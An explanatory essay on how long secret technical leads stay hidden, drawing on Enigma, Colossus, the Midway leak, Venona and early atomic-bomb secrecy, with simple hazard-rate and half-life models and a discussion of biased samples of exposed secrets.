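# How long a small group can keep a transformative technical lead hidden

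## What it means to keep a technical lead hidden

A technical lead is a capability that one group has and its rivals do not yet have. The group may have broken a cipher, built a new kind of weapon or trained an AI model that outperforms all others. Groups often hide such a lead because rivals who learn of it can copy it or protect themselves against it. Historians can determine how long some of these secrets lasted, and forecasters can use that record to help estimate how long a similar secret could last today, for instance inside a company that has made a large advance in AI and not released it.

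How long a technical lead stays hidden depends on whom the group is hiding it from. At the end of 1932, three mathematicians at the Polish army's Cipher Bureau began to read messages from Enigma, the cipher machine that the German armed forces relied on through the Second World War. In July 1939 Poland gave its results to France and Britain, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read Enigma traffic for most of the war. The Soviet Union, Britain's ally, learned of the British work from a spy by 1943. The English-speaking public learned of it in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the security of the decrypts, published *The Ultra Secret*.

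### Three dates

Such a secret has three key dates, all counted from the first working result. The awareness date is when a rival first learns that the capability exists, the matching date is when a rival can first do the same thing, and the disclosure date is when the public learns of the capability. For Enigma, the first working result was the Polish success of 1932. Britain and France matched Poland after about six and a half years, the Soviet Union knew of the capability after about ten, and the public learned of it after about 42. Counting from Bletchley Park's wartime solutions of early 1940 would reduce the public figure to 34 years.

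The dates can come in any order. A rival who makes the same discovery independently reaches the matching date without knowing that someone else got there first. This may have happened with Enigma. According to the historian Harold Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, David Kahn listed no Western success against the machine in his 1967 history of codebreaking but held that Soviet specialists had cracked Enigma messages by 1942.

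Disclosure is the hardest of the three to date, because the public may not believe or even notice a secret when it is printed. Gustave Bertrand, the French intelligence officer who had helped the Poles, told much of the story in a 1973 French book. Deutsch found that it caused hardly a stir among British and American readers, and that historians had discounted earlier claims in French and German journals because they appeared alongside other doubtful sensations. The journalist Malcolm Muggeridge also gave away part of the secret in a 1973 volume of memoirs, according to a note in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*. The news took hold in 1974, a little after it first appeared.

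### Ciphers, keys and what there is to hide

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. A key is the changeable setting that sender and receiver share, so many people can use the same rule without being able to read one another's messages. Cryptanalysis is reading or weakening a cipher without being given the key.

Marian Rejewski's *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* describes the wiring of the machine's rotating drums as one secret and the daily key as another. The wiring was fixed, but the key changed, and the operator also chose a short setting for each message. The three drums alone allowed 105,456 arrangements, and a plugboard that swapped six pairs of letters multiplied this by about 100 billion. The Germans reasoned that an enemy who captured a machine still couldn't read messages without the key. They had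 to rely on this because, by Rejewski's estimate, between 100,000 and 200,000 machines with identical wiring were in service during the war. *Keys, codes and a cracking story* (Times Higher Education, 2001), by the mathematician James Reeds, explains that the Germans used dozens of different Enigma keys at any time and changed most of them daily, so Bletchley Park had to keep solving new ones.

A group can hide the fact that it has a capability, or hide only how the capability works. For a codebreaker, hiding the fact matters more, because an enemy who learns that its cipher is being read can replace it without knowing how it was broken. In a December 1974 review of Winterbotham's book, Kahn gave this as the likely reason Britain kept quiet about breaking Enigma for so long after the war. Britain had collected as many of the tens of thousands of Enigma machines as it could find and later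 sold them to newly independent countries, which would presumably have stopped using them had they known.

The methods stayed secret after the codebreaking itself became public. Security rules still barred Winterbotham from explaining how Bletchley Park had solved the later machines, and Gordon Welchman, who helped design the British codebreaking equipment, published his account only in 1982. The British official history at first gave a garbled version of how the Poles broke Enigma, in which a spy stole a machine from a German factory. Its editors corrected this after Rejewski wrote a rebuttal, according to Diplomat Magazine's *I am the one who broke the Enigma*.

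### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person who knows the central fact. Most people who work on a secret project are not insiders, because managers practise compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information that the task requires. *History Today* (2015), an internal newsletter of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, reprinted a recollection by John Cairncross, the Bletchley Park translator who spied for Moscow: "I never got to know anyone apart from my direct operational colleagues".

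Any estimate of how likely people are to leak a secret depends on how many people knew it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, by the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), uses three exposed scandals to estimate the yearly chance that one participant gives a secret away. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, Grimes used a figure of 30,000 people, the entire staff of the NSA. He acknowledged that far fewer would have known of the programme, and chose the high figure to keep his estimate of the leak rate low. If only 300 had known, the same six years of secrecy would imply a leak rate per person about a hundred times higher. The number of insiders is rarely as easy to find as the number of staff, so estimates of this kind carry a large error even without other problems.

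### How a secret ends

Hidden leads end in five ways.

- **An insider tells.** Grimes includes deliberate whistleblowing and plain accident under this heading. Bertrand's book belongs here.
- **A spy steals it.** Cairncross passed the Soviets general knowledge of British codebreaking, along with decrypts from Tunny, a German cipher machine more sophisticated than Enigma. He was an insider too, but a spy informs one rival and leaves everyone else in the dark.
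- **Outsiders rediscover it.** Independent rediscovery means that outsiders reach the same result without a leak. No amount of discipline inside the group prevents it.
- **Its use or its physical traces expose it.** Each time a commander acts on a decrypted message, the enemy has a chance to wonder how he knew.
- **The owner announces it.** After the books of 1974 and 1975 Britain partly declassified Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley Park had built to attack Tunny. The computer scientist Brian Randell (2017), in *Ultra revelations*, recalls receiving official permission in July 1975 to investigate the project and publish what he found.

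Using a hidden capability can reveal it, so its holders have to weigh the benefit of each use against the risk of exposure. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, decrypted German messages sometimes helped the Royal Air Force position its fighters in advance. Radar provided a believable explanation for the successful interceptions, and according to a CIA-released review of Winterbotham's book, this cover was good enough to fool the Germans and most of the English. Churchill called the decrypts "Boniface" so that an enemy agent who came across the name would think it referred to a human spy.

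A technology can also be discovered through the traces it leaves, even if its owner has not used it in a way that affects an enemy. On July 15, 1928, Polish listeners noticed a marked change in the letter frequencies of German army messages and, according to Kahn, soon concluded that the Germans had adopted Enigma. Rejewski writes that the Polish Cipher Bureau had already examined a commercial Enigma, which reached Warsaw customs from Germany around the turn of 1928 in a parcel labelled as radio equipment. A representative of a German firm demanded the parcel's return so insistently that customs officers grew suspicious and called in the Bureau, whose staff spent a weekend examining the machine and then resealed the box.

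Different ways of losing a secret can affect different dates. A spy usually brings forward one rival's awareness date, and may pass on enough for that rival to match the capability. An insider who publishes sets the disclosure date, and an announcement by the owner informs everyone at once. A claim such as "the secret lasted ten years" means little unless it specifies whether the count ended when a rival became aware of the lead, when a rival matched it, or when it became public.

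### Hazard rates and half-lives

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a secret still intact ends. Suppose that a secret faces several hazards, written h1, h2 and so on, one for each way it can end, and that each stays constant over time. The hazards then add, and the chance that the secret survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(h1 + h2 + ...) t).

The half-life, the time by which half of a set of comparable secrets have ended, follows from setting S(t) to one half:

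half-life = ln 2 / (h1 + h2 + ...), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Take an invented case with these yearly hazards:

| Way of ending | Hazard per year |
|---|---|
| An insider tells | 0.05 |
| A spy steals it | 0.04 |
| Outsiders rediscover it | 0.08 |
| Use or traces expose it | 0.02 |
| The owner announces it | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.20** |

The half-life is 0.693 / 0.20, or about three and a half years. The lead has a chance of exp(−1), or about 37 percent, of staying hidden for five years and about 14 percent of staying hidden for ten. Perfect protection against spies would lower the total hazard to 0.16 and lengthen the half-life to only 4.3 years, because the other hazards remain. Doubling the number of insiders, if each is equally likely to talk, would instead raise the insider hazard to 0.10 and shorten the half-life to 2.8 years.

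The arithmetic is valid only if changing one hazard leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true in practice. For example, a group that avoids exposure by no longer using its capability may lose the reason for having it, and a group that recruits more people to stay ahead of rediscovery also has more insiders who could leak the secret.

Grimes modelled only leaks by insiders. He wrote the yearly hazard from N insiders as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any given insider leaks in a year. For small groups this is almost exactly Np, so the hazard grows in proportion to the number of insiders. For very large groups it levels off at one per year, an artefact of the algebra that means even a plot with a million members takes three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in his model.

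Hazards also change with time. The risk of a leak falls as insiders die, while the risk of rediscovery rises as outside researchers improve. In his original paper, Grimes multiplied the hazard at a given moment by the total time elapsed. For a one-off event whose participants gradually die, this gave a chance of exposure that climbed to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell. The chance that a secret has come out by a given date cannot fall as time passes, because exposure cannot be undone. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, instead summed the hazard over time (an integral), so the cumulative chance of exposure can only rise.

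The term half-life is also used more loosely. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, the lawyer Peter Swire argued in 2015 that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out well before that. He pointed to hackers' theft of personnel records on 22 million American government employees and family members. In the terms used here, a fall in half-life from 25 years to five would mean that the total hazard had risen from about 3 percent a year to about 14 percent.

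### Missing secrets and unfinished ones

Hazards estimated from history are biased because the sample leaves out secrets that nobody has revealed. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues against Grimes that because nobody can name a secret that is still perfectly kept, nobody knows what fraction of secrets come out.

Lists of exposed secrets make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because they leave out the ones still hidden. Statisticians call this problem right truncation, and it also arises early in epidemics. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of a list of people who had died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Anyone on that list whose symptoms began on March 31 must have died within five days, so the list makes the disease appear to kill faster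 than it does. Similarly, imagine 100 secrets that all began in 2016 and have a true half-life of ten years. By 2026 about 50 have come out, and a historian who studies only those finds that half of them ended within 4.2 years.

Better curve-fitting does not solve this problem. Seaman and colleagues show that the proportion of cases lasting longer than the period observed cannot be estimated from data cut off in this way, and that a model can fit the visible cases perfectly while being wrong about the rest. They warn in particular about mixtures, in which most cases end quickly and a minority last much longer. Secrets could well be such a mixture, with most of the known examples coming from careless groups. Grimes conceded that relying on exposed cases might make his leak rate too high, but replied that his generous headcounts lowered it. Both effects are real, but we cannot check whether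 they cancel, because the first depends on cases that nobody has seen.

Hagen also objects that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose, so later exposure does not mean they failed. The 1974 disclosure that Britain had broken Enigma, for example, came too late to harm its war effort. This objection applies directly to technical leads.

Other secrets are known to exist but have not yet ended. An outsider knows only their minimum duration, which statisticians call right censoring. The method behind the wartime Enigma solutions was one such secret in 1974, when readers knew that Bletchley Park had succeeded but could not yet learn how. Censored cases are much easier to handle than missing ones, provided they are kept in the data. If three secrets ended after two, four and six years, while two others are still intact after eight and ten, and the hazard is constant,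 its best estimate is the number of endings divided by the total years of secrecy observed. That is 3 / 30, or 0.10 a year, for a half-life of 6.9 years. Dropping the two intact secrets gives 3 / 12 and a half-life of 2.8 years, while counting them as though they had ended today gives 5 / 30 and a half-life of 4.2 years.

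## Enigma and Venona, 1932 to 1995

The Polish Cipher Bureau prepared for machine ciphers years before it could read one. At the end of 1928 it set up a cryptology course in Poznań for mathematics students fluent in German. On September 1, 1932 it hired three of the graduates, Jerzy Różycki, Henryk Zygalski and Marian Rejewski, for permanent work in Warsaw. That autumn Rejewski's superiors told him to resume the study of the military Enigma, which his predecessors had abandoned. By the end of the year he had worked out the machine's wiring without ever having seen one.

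### The doubled message key

He attacked Enigma by exploiting a German precaution against bad radio reception. An operator chose three letters as the starting position of the drums for his message. To tell the recipient what they were, he typed them twice on a machine set to the day's common position and sent the six resulting letters at the start of the message. The first and fourth letters of every message were therefore encryptions of the same letter, as were the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

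The letters A to F stand for the scramblings that the machine applied to the first six letters of a message. Each is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the alphabet. An eavesdropper could not see A or D separately, but he could see their combination, AD, because each message linked its first letter to its fourth. If one message had d first and v fourth, another v and p, and another p and f, then AD took d to v, v to p, and p to f. Rejewski found that about 60 messages from one day were enough to complete these chains, which always closed into loops called cycles.

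The cycles had a pattern. A reflecting drum sent the current back through the machine, so at any one setting Enigma swapped letters in pairs: if t gave z, then z gave t. Rejewski proved that when two such sets of swaps are combined, the resulting cycles come in pairs of equal length. The mathematician Bill Casselman (2009), in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, gives an example with eight letters. Let X swap a with h, g with f, c with b and e with d, and let Y swap a with d, b with f, e with c and g with h. Applying X and then Y produces the cycles (a g b e) and (h d c f). A codebreaker who knows only the cycles writes one of them above the other reversed:

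a g b e
h f c d

Each column is one of the swaps in X. The codebreaker doesn't know which letter starts the lower row, but there are only four choices, which leaves four of the 105 ways to pair eight letters. Twenty-six letters can be paired in about 7.9 trillion ways, but when an Enigma combination formed two cycles of 13 letters, only 13 of those were possible.

Rejewski then relied on the operators' habits, guessing that some chose lazy keys such as aaa. On one day he describes, a and s each formed a cycle of length one in AD, so the first scrambling had to turn a into s. Three of the enciphered keys he discusses began with s. In two of them, the second letter belonged to a nine-letter cycle while a belonged to a three-letter one, so neither could stand for aaa. The remaining key, syx scw, fitted aaa in every position, and on that assumption many other keys came out as bbb, ccc and the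 like. When the Germans later banned triple letters, operators began to avoid even a single repetition, a pattern Rejewski could also use.

### The wiring and the French documents

Rejewski now had A to F without knowing anything about the wiring or the daily key. He wrote each of them as the path of the current through the machine:

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

B = S H P² N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹ P⁻² H⁻¹ S⁻¹

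and so on to F. S is the plugboard, H the wiring between the keyboard and the drums, N the right-hand drum, and Q everything beyond it, which stood still during the first six letters of most messages. P shifts the alphabet by one place and accounts for the turning of the drum, and a raised −1 means the same step in reverse. P was known. S, H, N and Q were not, and six equations with four unknown permutations were too hard to solve directly.

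Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German army's cipher office, was selling documents to French intelligence, and Gustave Bertrand passed them to Warsaw. The documents included tables of daily keys for September and October 1932, which removed one of the unknowns by giving Rejewski the plugboard settings. They did not include the wiring. Bertrand had also offered Schmidt's material to French and British codebreakers, who made little progress with it.

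For H, Rejewski first tried the keyboard order used in the commercial Enigma, without success. He then guessed correctly that the Germans had connected the keys in alphabetical order. Dillwyn Knox, a leading British codebreaker, had been struggling with the machine's wiring and was in a sour mood when he met the Poles in July 1939, according to History News Network's *How Poles cracked Nazi Enigma secret*.

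With S and H known, Rejewski could strip them and the outer shifts from A, B and C, leaving three simpler permutations, U, V and W. Multiplying these out gives

VW = (N P⁻¹ N⁻¹)(UV)(N P N⁻¹).

So VW has the same cycles as UV, with the letters relabelled by the rule N P N⁻¹. Lining up the cycles of UV and VW gives a short list of possible rules, and comparing the next pair of permutations in the same way identifies the right one. Because P only moves each letter to the next, that rule determines the wiring of N except for a rotation, which leaves 26 versions to try. At that time the Germans changed the order of the drums once a quarter. September and October fell in different quarters, so a different drum was on the right in each month, and the two tables gave the wiring of two drums.

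### From a few insiders to thousands

The insiders who can be named are the three mathematicians, the Bureau's chief Gwido Langer, the head of its German section Maksymilian Ciężki, and a handful of engineers at AVA, the Warsaw radio company that built copies of the machine. With the clerks who deciphered messages and the staff officers who received them, the total was probably a few dozen. Poland did not tell France about the break, although French documents had made it possible. Bertrand, who had supplied the documents, did not learn that they had worked until July 1939.

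In December 1938 the Germans added two drums to the set from which Enigma operators chose three, which raised the number of possible drum orders from 6 to 60. The Polish Cipher Bureau lacked the equipment to test them all. On July 25 and 26, 1939, it explained its methods to French and British visitors near Warsaw and promised each country a copy of the Enigma machine. Sharing the secret made exposure more likely, but it also preserved the capability when Germany invaded Poland five weeks later.

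The secret then survived the capture of several people who knew parts of it. German forces caught Langer and Ciężki in 1943 as they tried to leave occupied France. Under interrogation they admitted that Poland had read some Enigma messages before the war, but persuaded their questioners that later changes to the machine had ended this. The Germans also arrested Schmidt that year, after a French agent betrayed him, and he died in September. So by the end of 1943 German investigators knew that someone had sold Enigma keys and that a foreign service had once read the cipher, but German forces kept using it.

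Bletchley Park grew to about 10,000 people. Its managers divided the work among huts and sections and forbade staff to discuss their work outside their own section. Many of the women who ran the key-finding machines never saw a decrypted message. Everyone signed the Official Secrets Act, and nearly all kept quiet for three decades. Any model of leaks has to account for that record.

### Rules for using the decrypts

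The British called the decrypts Ultra and limited who could see them and how commanders could act on them. Winterbotham set up small Special Liaison Units at the main headquarters in the field. A unit officer showed each message to a short list of named recipients, then took it back or destroyed it. People who knew the secret were not supposed to go where the enemy might capture them. Commanders could not order an attack that only a decrypt could explain. When the British already knew a convoy's course, they would first send a reconnaissance aircraft over it and make sure the ships' crews saw the plane.

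Attempts to hide the codebreaking could fail by accident. In June 1941, after the sinking of the battleship Bismarck, decrypts revealed the positions of the German supply ships waiting in the Atlantic. The Admiralty deliberately left two of them, the Gedania and the Gonzenheim, alone to protect the secret, but British warships came across both by chance. The German navy lost its supply network within weeks and opened an inquiry, which concluded that the cipher was secure.

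German naval officers reexamined Enigma's security in early 1943, when German codebreakers were reading Allied reports that gave U-boat positions with disturbing accuracy. Erhard Maertens, the head of the naval communications service, concluded that radar and radio direction-finding could explain nearly all of the reports. This was a reasonable explanation for most individual sinkings, since Allied aircraft did carry good radar, and the officers considered the incidents mostly one by one.

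The German inquiries also treated the number of possible Enigma keys as proof of security, because no enemy could try them all. Bletchley Park avoided trying every key by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as a routine weather heading, and using electromechanical machines called bombes to discard every setting that contradicted the guess. The investigators were also often judging a system that they or their colleagues were responsible for.

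The Germans could hurt the British badly with a small change to Enigma, even without knowing it had been broken. On February 1, 1942, the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor as a precaution, and Bletchley Park could not read their main cipher again until December. If the Germans had known Enigma was broken, they could have made similar or greater changes on every network.

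### What Moscow knew

John Cairncross had made Moscow aware of Britain's codebreaking by 1943, but Britain did not know this. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, came under suspicion after his fellow spies Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean fled in 1951. British intelligence obtained confessions from Anthony Blunt and Cairncross only after Philby defected in 1963. The British had guarded Ultra for some twenty years from a rival that already knew of it. A group that holds a secret usually can't tell when a rival learns of it, so it will tend to overestimate how long its lead stayed hidden.

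Britain kept silent after the war, probably to protect its reading of other countries' Enigma messages. Rejewski had returned to Poland and worked as a clerk for various firms in Bydgoszcz until he retired in February 1967. That year Władysław Kozaczuk, a Polish colonel and military historian, published a book in Warsaw saying that Polish cryptologists had broken Enigma. Few people in the West noticed it, and Bertrand's 1973 book drew little more attention. Winterbotham's 1974 account succeeded partly because it was in English, written for a popular audience, and came from an insider whom British readers could identify.

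### Colossus

Colossus took longer to become public. The Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers and his team built it to find the settings of the Tunny cipher machine, and it started work at Bletchley Park in early 1944. Ten were running at the end of the war. Britain dismantled most of them, destroyed many of the drawings, and kept two for its peacetime codebreakers until about 1960. The government released photographs and a short description in 1975. It released the full technical details in 2000 with the *General Report on Tunny*, a 500-page account that three of the wartime codebreakers had written in 1945. The existence of Colossus stayed hidden for 31 years, and a complete description of its use for 56.

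The engineering lead was much shorter because outsiders reached electronic computing independently within about two years. In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania announced ENIAC, a large electronic computer. Its designers knew nothing of Colossus, and the world credited them with being first. British secrecy continued to protect the attack on the cipher, though.

### The Midway story

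The United States had a comparable secret in the Pacific, where its navy was reading part of Japan's main naval code. This is how American commanders knew the Japanese fleet was heading for Midway Atoll. On June 7, 1942, three days after the battle began, the *Chicago Tribune* published a story saying that the navy had known of the plan beforehand and listing the Japanese ships involved. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had learned the contents of a secret dispatch while travelling on a transport with a naval officer, Morton Seligman.

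The government tried to prosecute, and a grand jury met in August. The navy would not explain in testimony why the story mattered, since that would have confirmed the codebreaking, and the jurors returned no indictment. The court kept the proceedings sealed until 2016. At the end of August 1942, Congressman Elmer Holland denounced the newspaper on the House floor and said openly that the navy had broken the Japanese code.

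Japan replaced the code in mid-August, and some American officers blamed the *Tribune*. But the Japanese navy changed its codes periodically anyway, and historians have found no sign that anyone in Tokyo connected the change with the story, which did not mention codes. American codebreakers later broke the new code. The leak became public within days but seems never to have reached Japan. That was due to luck rather than good security, and one case is weak evidence that rivals ignore what newspapers print.

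### Venona

Venona was the last of several code names for an American project to read Soviet telegrams. The project started on February 1, 1943, at Arlington Hall in Virginia, the headquarters of the army's codebreakers. Gene Grabeel, a young former schoolteacher, began by sorting thousands of messages that the army had collected since 1939.

The telegrams should have been unbreakable. A Soviet clerk turned words into numbers with a codebook and then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a booklet whose only other copy belonged to the recipient. If the pad is truly random and each page serves for only one message, the result gives a codebreaker nothing to work with. But the Soviet office that manufactured the pads had duplicated some of the pages. Suppose that two messages, m1 and m2, use the same page k. The ciphertexts are c1 = m1 + k and c2 = m2 + k, and subtracting one from the other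 gives

c1 − c2 = m1 − m2.

Subtracting one message from another enciphered with the same random numbers cancels those numbers and leaves the difference between the two coded messages, which has patterns that analysts can exploit. Analysts still had to reconstruct the codebook word by word. According to Robert Louis Benson, the NSA security officer who became the project's historian, 49 percent of the 1944 telegrams from the New York office of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were readable, compared with 15 percent from 1943 and 1.8 percent from 1942. The proportion depended heavily on how many pages the Soviets had reused.

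Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first weakness in the autumn of 1943, and Cecil Phillips and others broke into the KGB's cipher system in 1944. The linguist Meredith Gardner first read parts of KGB messages in the summer of 1946. On December 20 he deciphered a 1944 telegram that listed leading scientists on the American atomic bomb project.

William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist at Arlington Hall and a Soviet agent, looked over Gardner's shoulder as he filled in the worksheet, Gardner later recalled. According to the NSA's internal history of the project, written by Benson with Phillips (1995), Weisband arrived without the usual security check, and a colonel who liked him vouched for him. He probably joined the Russian unit in about January 1945. As one of its best linguists, he had good reason to help on anybody's problem, and he asked the unit's secretary to show him any interesting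 papers. He could see all of Arlington Hall's Russian work until it was divided up in about late 1948.

Moscow may have known something even earlier. Elizabeth Bentley, a KGB courier who went to the FBI in 1945, said the KGB had picked up limited information about the American effort during 1944. If so, Moscow knew of the effort about two years before the Americans could read any KGB message.

Weisband never confessed, so what he told Moscow has to be inferred. During 1948 one important Soviet cipher system after another went out of use, often soon after the Americans had begun to read it. The NSA's historians had little doubt that he contributed to this, though they could not attribute any single change to him with certainty. The American reaction resembled the German one. A US Navy study in October 1948 found no clear evidence of a leak and judged the Soviet changes reasonable security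 measures. Some senior officers suspected a spy, but nothing they did exposed Weisband.

The FBI found Weisband through Venona itself. In 1949 it identified a KGB courier in the decrypts, the courier named an aircraft worker, and in April 1950 the worker identified Weisband as the man who had collected secrets from him in 1941 and 1942. A court jailed Weisband for a year for contempt after he failed to follow a grand jury's instructions. The government never tried him for espionage. Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section, told historians that his agency had been happy to avoid the public exposure of a trial.

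Compartmentalisation then hid the case from people who needed to know. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner on the decrypts, did not learn that Weisband had been close to the project. In 1979 analysts issued a translation of a 1943 telegram about an agent code-named ZVENO, who was finishing a four-week Italian course at a place in Virginia whose name ended in "-ington". Weisband had been on a course at Arlington Hall at that time. The NSA's historians concluded that ZVENO was possibly Weisband, and suspected that the 1979 analysts had never heard the facts of his case.

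Philby, the second known source, reached Washington in October 1949 as British liaison to the CIA and FBI, and received summaries of Venona translations as part of his job. The CIA got its official briefing only in 1953, according to Benson, although some of its staff had seen early reports in 1948. Historians still dispute whether President Truman knew of Venona. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that he did not. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists challenged that conclusion, according to the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence (2000), after finding an FBI memo of October 1950 on which the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, suggested sending the substance of one decrypt to Truman's intelligence adviser.

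Venona remained useful after it was betrayed because the telegrams were already in American files and the Soviets could not take them back. Betrayal would have made Ultra worthless, because Germany was still using the cipher it depended on and could replace it. American and British analysts worked on the same stock of Venona messages until October 1, 1980. But Moscow could warn its agents. Philby saw that investigators were closing in on Maclean, and his warning gave Maclean and Burgess time to escape.

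In July 1948, newspapers reported Bentley's claim that an aide to President Roosevelt had told his Soviet contact that the Americans were about to break the Russian code. The public heard virtually nothing else about the code-breaking for almost 30 years, according to *Venona*, a collection of documents that the NSA and CIA published jointly (Benson and Warner, 1996). The FBI left the decrypts out of the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had passed secrets to the Soviets. A 1956 memo to Hoover, reported by History News Network, gave as one reason the fear that disclosure would help Moscow limit the damage to its spy networks, although Moscow had by then known about Venona for years.

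Memoirs published in the 1980s, including Lamphere's, told part of the Venona story. When Benson proposed an internal history in about 1981, the head of the NSA office that had run the project refused because the subject was too sensitive. The agency agreed ten years later. On July 11, 1995, the CIA held a public ceremony to release the first 49 translations (National Cryptologic Foundation, *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar, 2024). Nearly all of the roughly 2,900 others followed by the autumn of 1996.

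### Which dates each secret protected

| Secret | First working result | Awareness date | Matching date | Disclosure date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | December 1932 | Germany: not during the war; Soviet Union: by 1943 | Britain and France: July 1939, with Polish help | 1974 |
| Colossus | Early 1944 | Not established | Electronic computing: 1946 | 1975; full account 2000 |
| Japanese naval code | Before June 1942 | Japan: no sign that it noticed during the war | None known | June 1942 |
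| Venona | 1946 | Soviet Union: between 1944 and 1949 | Does not apply | July 1995 |

The Allies needed above all to keep Germany from learning that they had broken Enigma, and they did so until the end of the war, even though the Soviet Union learned of the work. The Midway leak made American codebreaking public in June 1942, but apparently did not make Japan aware of it any sooner. Britain kept Colossus secret for decades after others had caught up with the technology.

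Unusually, the Soviet Union learned of Venona before or soon after the project's first useful result. It had no need to match the capability, since it had written the messages. American secrecy then kept the project from the public for about another 45 years. Some of that secrecy may still have been useful, because Moscow could not be sure which telegrams the Americans had read.

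## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The atomic bomb grew out of published physics, whereas the Polish codebreakers started from a discovery that nobody outside their office knew about. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can make a uranium nucleus split, or fission. When the news reached New York in January 1939, nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons. If each split released enough neutrons to cause two more, the number of splits would double at every step, and about 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. The possibility of a fission bomb was common knowledge during 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986).

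### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in New York without a job, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission neutrons. He said he would cable if his colleagues agreed to this. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened from the participants' papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. Szilard's cable never came, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

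Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing within days. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to delay publication. The crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. Under Szilard's plan, journals would receive papers and record who had been first, but not print them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts. Within about two weeks, Szilard and his friends had the support of two prominent British physicists, a competing group in Washington and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr.

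In the first week of April, Joliot's group refused to join the secrecy pact. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they didn't believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. An American news release had wrongly announced that the Washington group had made the same discovery as the French, so Joliot's group thought the secret was already out.

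Szilard wanted to keep withholding papers even without the French. He expected them to join because Columbia would be able to read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's. His colleagues thought secrecy was now hopeless and released their papers, ending the pact after less than three weeks. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Soon afterwards physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about uranium, and George Thomson alerted the British government.

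The pact required every group able to do the experiment to agree, and there were only two. It still failed, because each group had reason to keep quiet only if it trusted the other to do the same. A government or company that makes its own discovery needs no such agreement to keep it secret.

### Censorship by the physicists

Szilard's second attempt at secrecy went better, because war had changed his colleagues' minds. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. This made it suitable as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing too many. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the number, but George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, eventually told Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded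 that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secret held partly because the Germans made a mistake, and a correct measurement would have matched Fermi's without any leak.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the same process without connecting it with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the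 University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks he had stopped all sensitive American publication on the subject, with no government involvement.

Breit's censorship kept the results secret, but the censorship itself was not secret. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little unclassified research remained.

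### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes fissions on its own. After Germany invaded in 1941, he served in the air force but kept looking for new work on fission. He found that American journals had stopped publishing it and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb in secret. Anyone who knew how much they had been publishing could have drawn the same conclusion. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

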